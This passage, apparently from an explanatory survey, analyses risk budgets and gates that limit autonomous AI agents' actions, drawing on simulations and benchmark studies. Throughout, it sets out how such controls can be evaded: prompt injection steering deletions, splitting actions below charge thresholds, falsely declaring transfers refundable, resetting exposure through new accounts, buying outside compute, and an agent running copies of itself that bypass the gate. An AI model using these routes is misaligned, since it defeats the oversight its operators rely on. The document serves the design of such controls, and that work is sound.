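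The actions do not have to be independent, and the agent may choose each one after seeing the results of earlier ones, just as an analyst may choose the next private query after seeing an answer. When the probabilities are small, the sum is also close to the exact risk for independent actions. For 100 actions at 0.1% each, the sum gives a bound of 10%, while the exact risk, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, is 9.5%.

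But each probability has to be correct given the history. Suppose one of ten databases has no backup, and the gate has no record of which one, so it charges 10% for deleting any of them. If the agent has read a log that identifies the database without a backup, and a prompt injection makes it delete that one, the true probability is 100%. The estimate therefore has to allow for anything that may have influenced the agent's choice, including material that the gate never received.

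The same calculation works for expected losses in dollars, but it limits only the average loss. A budget of $1,000 in expected losses allows an action with a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. To limit the loss in almost every case, the gate has to charge more than the expected loss.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) charge each action for the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or other recovery. Since nobody knows this loss in advance, they charge its *95% quantile*, the amount the loss does not exceed in 95% of cases. A trusted program deducts the charge from a shared budget before the action happens.

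They tested the idea in a simulation of a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it may order. The company can tolerate losses totaling $250,000 in a trading day. The agents normally order independently, but a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, each agent is 100 times as likely to propose an order.

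An order loses 25% of its value on average, and the 95% quantile is 52%. For orders of $20,000 each:

```
charge per order       = 52% of $20,000        = $10,400
orders within budget   = $250,000 / $10,400    ≈ 24
average loss per order = 25% of $20,000        = $5,000
average total loss     = 24 × $5,000           = $120,000
```

This is 48% of what the company can tolerate, which matches the simulation's result for the shared budget. Local checks on each order produced very different results:

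| Number of agents | Average loss with local checks | Average loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | about 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

With 50 agents, every order passed its local checks, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. It never did so with the shared budget. The figures in the middle column grow because the set-up adds agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. A limit on individual orders cannot replace a running total unless the company lowers the limit each time it adds an agent.

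A running total also limits the damage when attackers split one large action into many small ones. In another test, they split a $1.5 million transfer this way. The local checks allowed all of it, while the shared budget allowed $459,000. An alternative that stopped all agents once recorded losses reached the tolerance worked almost as well when losses were recorded immediately. With a delay of 50 time steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the orders had gone through before the losses were recorded.

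The shared budget blocks some useful work. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Afterwards the budget was empty, so routine orders had to wait for the next day. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 exceptions restored 93% of this later work and added $75,000 of possible losses, which the system recorded separately. Doubling the budget instead caused the company to exceed its tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

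### Declared charges and actual losses

These results assume correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Halving reduced the charge from 52% to 26%, which is close to the average loss, so a budget that charges each order its expected loss would have roughly the same result. An operator would more easily notice charges that are too high. At four times the correct charge, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed orders by value.

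Two further experiments show how charges can become too low. In the first, attackers got lower charges by declaring final transfers to be refundable. This let them move $1 million instead of $459,000, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The proposed defence is for the trusted program to determine each action's type itself, from the tool and address the action calls, and to charge anything it does not recognize at the highest rate that might apply.

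Nobody lied in the second experiment, but the event that made all the agents buy also made their orders harder to cancel, and the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. A $20,000 order then lost $15,000 on average, while the budget still charged $10,400. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no problem. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the system detected the event almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than no detection.

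Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether real agents respond to the same trigger in the same way. When different agents encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. This supports the assumption that agents act together, but it does not show how often such triggers occur outside benchmarks or whether the resulting losses are correlated.

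The system therefore offers two guarantees of different strength:

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The total of all declared charges stays within the budget | A correct ledger that identifies each agent, processes each reservation once and keeps its copies consistent |
| The actual losses stay within the budget, except with a small probability | All of the above, plus charges that are high enough and account for correlated losses |

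The first is an accounting guarantee, and types could help to enforce it. The online survey *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets* suggests a linear type for the purpose:

```
split_budget : RiskBudget ⊸ (RiskBudget, RiskBudget)
```

The survey claims that type checking ensures a program stays within the budget. This signature does not ensure this because, like the type in Token Budgets, it contains no amounts. Adding amounts would fix the splitting but leave the second guarantee as uncertain as before.

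### Why quantiles do not add up

Adding quantiles can give a total that is too low even when every charge is correct and the losses are independent. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing 100 units and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% quantile is 0, so its charge is also 0.

Now consider two independent actions of this kind:

```
P(no loss)           = 0.96 × 0.96   = 92.16%
P(loss of at most 100) = 1 − 0.04²   = 99.84%
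```

A total of 0 no longer covers 95% of cases, but 100 does, so the 95% quantile of the sum is 100, while the sum of the quantiles is 0. Since each action is charged 0, the ledger would allow any number of them. After 50 actions, the chance of at least one loss is 87%. An agent could also exploit this by splitting a riskier action into several that each have a risk below 5%.

Orders in the purchasing simulation nearly always lose something, so the problem does not arise there. It matters for rare disasters, which are the main reason to have a risk budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness of quantiles and mention *expected shortfall* as an alternative. At the 95% level, this is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

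| Measure | One action | Sum of two charges | Two independent actions | Two actions that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |

For one action, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so the average loss across them is 80. Two such charges add up to 160, which is at least the true figure in both of the last two columns. The sum is never too low, so a gate can add expected shortfalls without knowing how the losses are related. It can be higher than necessary, since two independent actions would need only 103.2.

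When an agent acts step by step, the gate might also rate one plan as riskier than another today, even though it will rate them as equally risky tomorrow whatever happens in between. Suppose both plans depend on a coin toss. After tails, neither can lose anything. After heads, plan A loses 100 with probability 20% and plan B loses 100 with probability 6%. The 95% quantile of the loss is then 100 for both plans after heads and 0 for both after tails. But before the toss, plan A has a 10% chance of a loss and a quantile of 100, while plan B has a 3% chance and a quantile of 0.

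Expected shortfall can also be inconsistent in this way. Because expected loss does not have this problem, the earlier sum of probabilities works for an agent that adapts its plans.

### A price relative to a safe alternative

An insurance researcher, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate that uses only risk measures without this inconsistency. It calculates the risk one step at a time, working backwards from the end. The charge for an action, which Chen calls a toll, depends on a comparison:

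```
toll = risk if the agent takes the action
     − risk if it takes the safe default instead
```

The *safe default* is a less committing version of the same action, and a contract fixes it in advance. For example, the safe default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment for someone to approve. If the toll would be negative, the gate charges nothing.

Since the gate cannot calculate tolls exactly, it uses estimates that should be too high. It executes an action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget, and then deducts the estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the safe default or asks a person.

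Chen proves that if, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with at least that probability the true tolls of the executed actions add up to no more than the initial budget. The proof is little more than addition, and Chen says that all the statistical difficulty lies in the assumption about the estimates. Standard methods for obtaining such estimates assume that future actions resemble past ones, which may not hold if the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it is charged. The tolls measure risk, so even when their total stays within the budget, a single action can cause a loss larger than the whole budget.

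Chen also shows how to prevent agents from saving money by splitting an action. The gate keeps a running total of *exposure*, for example the amount of money at stake, and charges for the increase in a fixed function of this total. Suppose the function is the square of the exposure divided by 100:

```
one action of 60:                     60²/100                    = 36
two actions of 30:                    30²/100 + (60² − 30²)/100  = 9 + 27 = 36
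two actions of 30, separate totals:   30²/100 + 30²/100          = 9 + 9  = 18
```

Splitting an action in two doesn't change the toll as long as both actions count towards the same total. But if the agent can start a new session, use another company's account or send a second agent, the exposure starts again from zero and the toll falls by half. Chen leaves this to the rules that determine which accounts belong together, so the guarantee depends on someone identifying all the related accounts.

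The implementation in *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes, three of which have no toll: reading data, adding data, and payments below a fixed limit. If the limit were $100, the toll alone would therefore not restrict a thousand $50 refunds. In a live test, three language models proposed actions on a real database, and the gate prevented all losses when the budget was low. This is modest evidence, because a gate with a low budget refuses most risky actions whether or not its charges are accurate. In the four environments Chen studied, the budget needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a designer cannot reuse one application's figure in another.

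### A threshold that rises each time

Some systems count an agent's actions without estimating losses. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of limits to defend against prompt injection. A language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as "at most 3 emails", and a conventional program enforces them strictly. *RATION* also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change something, and text tokens. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed below.

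When an agent would exceed such a threshold, the program holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the threshold starts at 20 calls, it develops as follows:

| Interventions so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 | 152 | 1,153 |

An agent that insists every time can make 1,000 calls after ten interventions, so the threshold sets no fixed cap. Its effect depends on whether the agent insists.

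On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without protection. The explicit limits and a list of permitted tools together reduced this rate to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks that agents completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecommunications tasks of another benchmark, DTap, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks any further.

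Du and colleagues also tried an injected message that told the agent to repeat any call the system questioned. It succeeded in only 0.6% of cases, but it was a weak attack even against an unprotected agent, where it succeeded in 9%. A rising threshold is a reasonable compromise for tasks where interruptions are disruptive and a few extra calls do little harm. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a rising threshold offers no guarantee, and a designer should use one of the strict limits instead.

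### When spending brings something back

All these budgets can fail if an action gives the agent new resources. The simplest case is a refund. A gate can return the unspent part of a payment's reservation, but it must not refund a charge for the probability of a disaster because the outcome was harmless. If each action has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster and the gate returns the 0.4% whenever nothing bad happens, an agent with a budget of 1% can continue indefinitely. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 98%.

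The charge is for taking the risk, so it must stay deducted even if all goes well, unless the action never took place and no longer can. A budget for actual losses can refund the difference when a receipt shows that an order lost less than its charge, but the refund allows more orders, each with its own chance of exceeding its charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not test refunds, so their figures do not include this effect.

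A budget that refills on a schedule has a similar weakness, as Apple's daily privacy allowance did. In the purchasing simulation, the budget reset each period, so attackers who spread their orders over three periods completed 72% of their plan.

If an agent can spend what it earns, a dollar budget does not limit its total risk. Suppose an agent with $100 buys goods for that amount and resells them at the same price, 50 times in a row. Its balance is correct throughout and never exceeds $100, but it has made purchases worth $5,000. If each purchase carries a 0.1% chance of serious harm, the total chance is up to 5%. Crediting earnings to the dollar budget is legitimate if the money has arrived, as with the deposit behind a wrapped coin, but earnings should not increase the risk budget.

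The most difficult case is a purchase that converts one limited resource into another. Suppose a company gives an agent $100 and allows it 10 hours of computing time. The gate records the dollars, and the company's own computers report the hours. An outside provider sells computing credit at $2 an hour:

| Event | Dollars left | Recorded hours left | Hours actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 0 |
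| The agent uses 8 hours on the company's computers | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| It buys 20 hours of credit for $40 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| It uses the credit | 60 | 2 | 28 |

The dollar account correctly shows $60 left after the agent spent $40. The computing account still shows 2 hours left, although the agent has used 28 hours under a limit of 10. Neither account contains an arithmetic error, and no token appears twice.

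A linear type for each budget would not catch this, because the program uses every token correctly. The gate's rules have to specify that the purchase affects both budgets. If the gate tried to charge the 20 hours when the agent asked to buy the credit, it would refuse the purchase, since only 2 hours were left. Alternatively, the company could allow purchases only from a provider that reports usage to the gate and stops at the limit.

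If neither is possible, the company can at least calculate the worst case. With $100 and a lowest price of $2 an hour, the agent can buy at most 50 hours, so the real limit is 60 hours instead of 10. This calculation fails if any provider offers free credit to new customers, because the agent could then open account after account without spending anything, much as the Ethereum attacker used an instruction that cost no gas. Under Chen's pricing rule, each new account might also start with zero exposure.

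Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter for the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. That would include whatever the agent does with the computing time. In principle, Chen's toll also includes it, because the toll compares the final losses after each alternative. But calculating the toll requires an assumption about how the agent will behave after the purchase. If the gate calculates it on the assumption that the agent will use the 20 hours to sort invoices, and the agent instead runs copies of itself that bypass the gate, the toll will be far too low.
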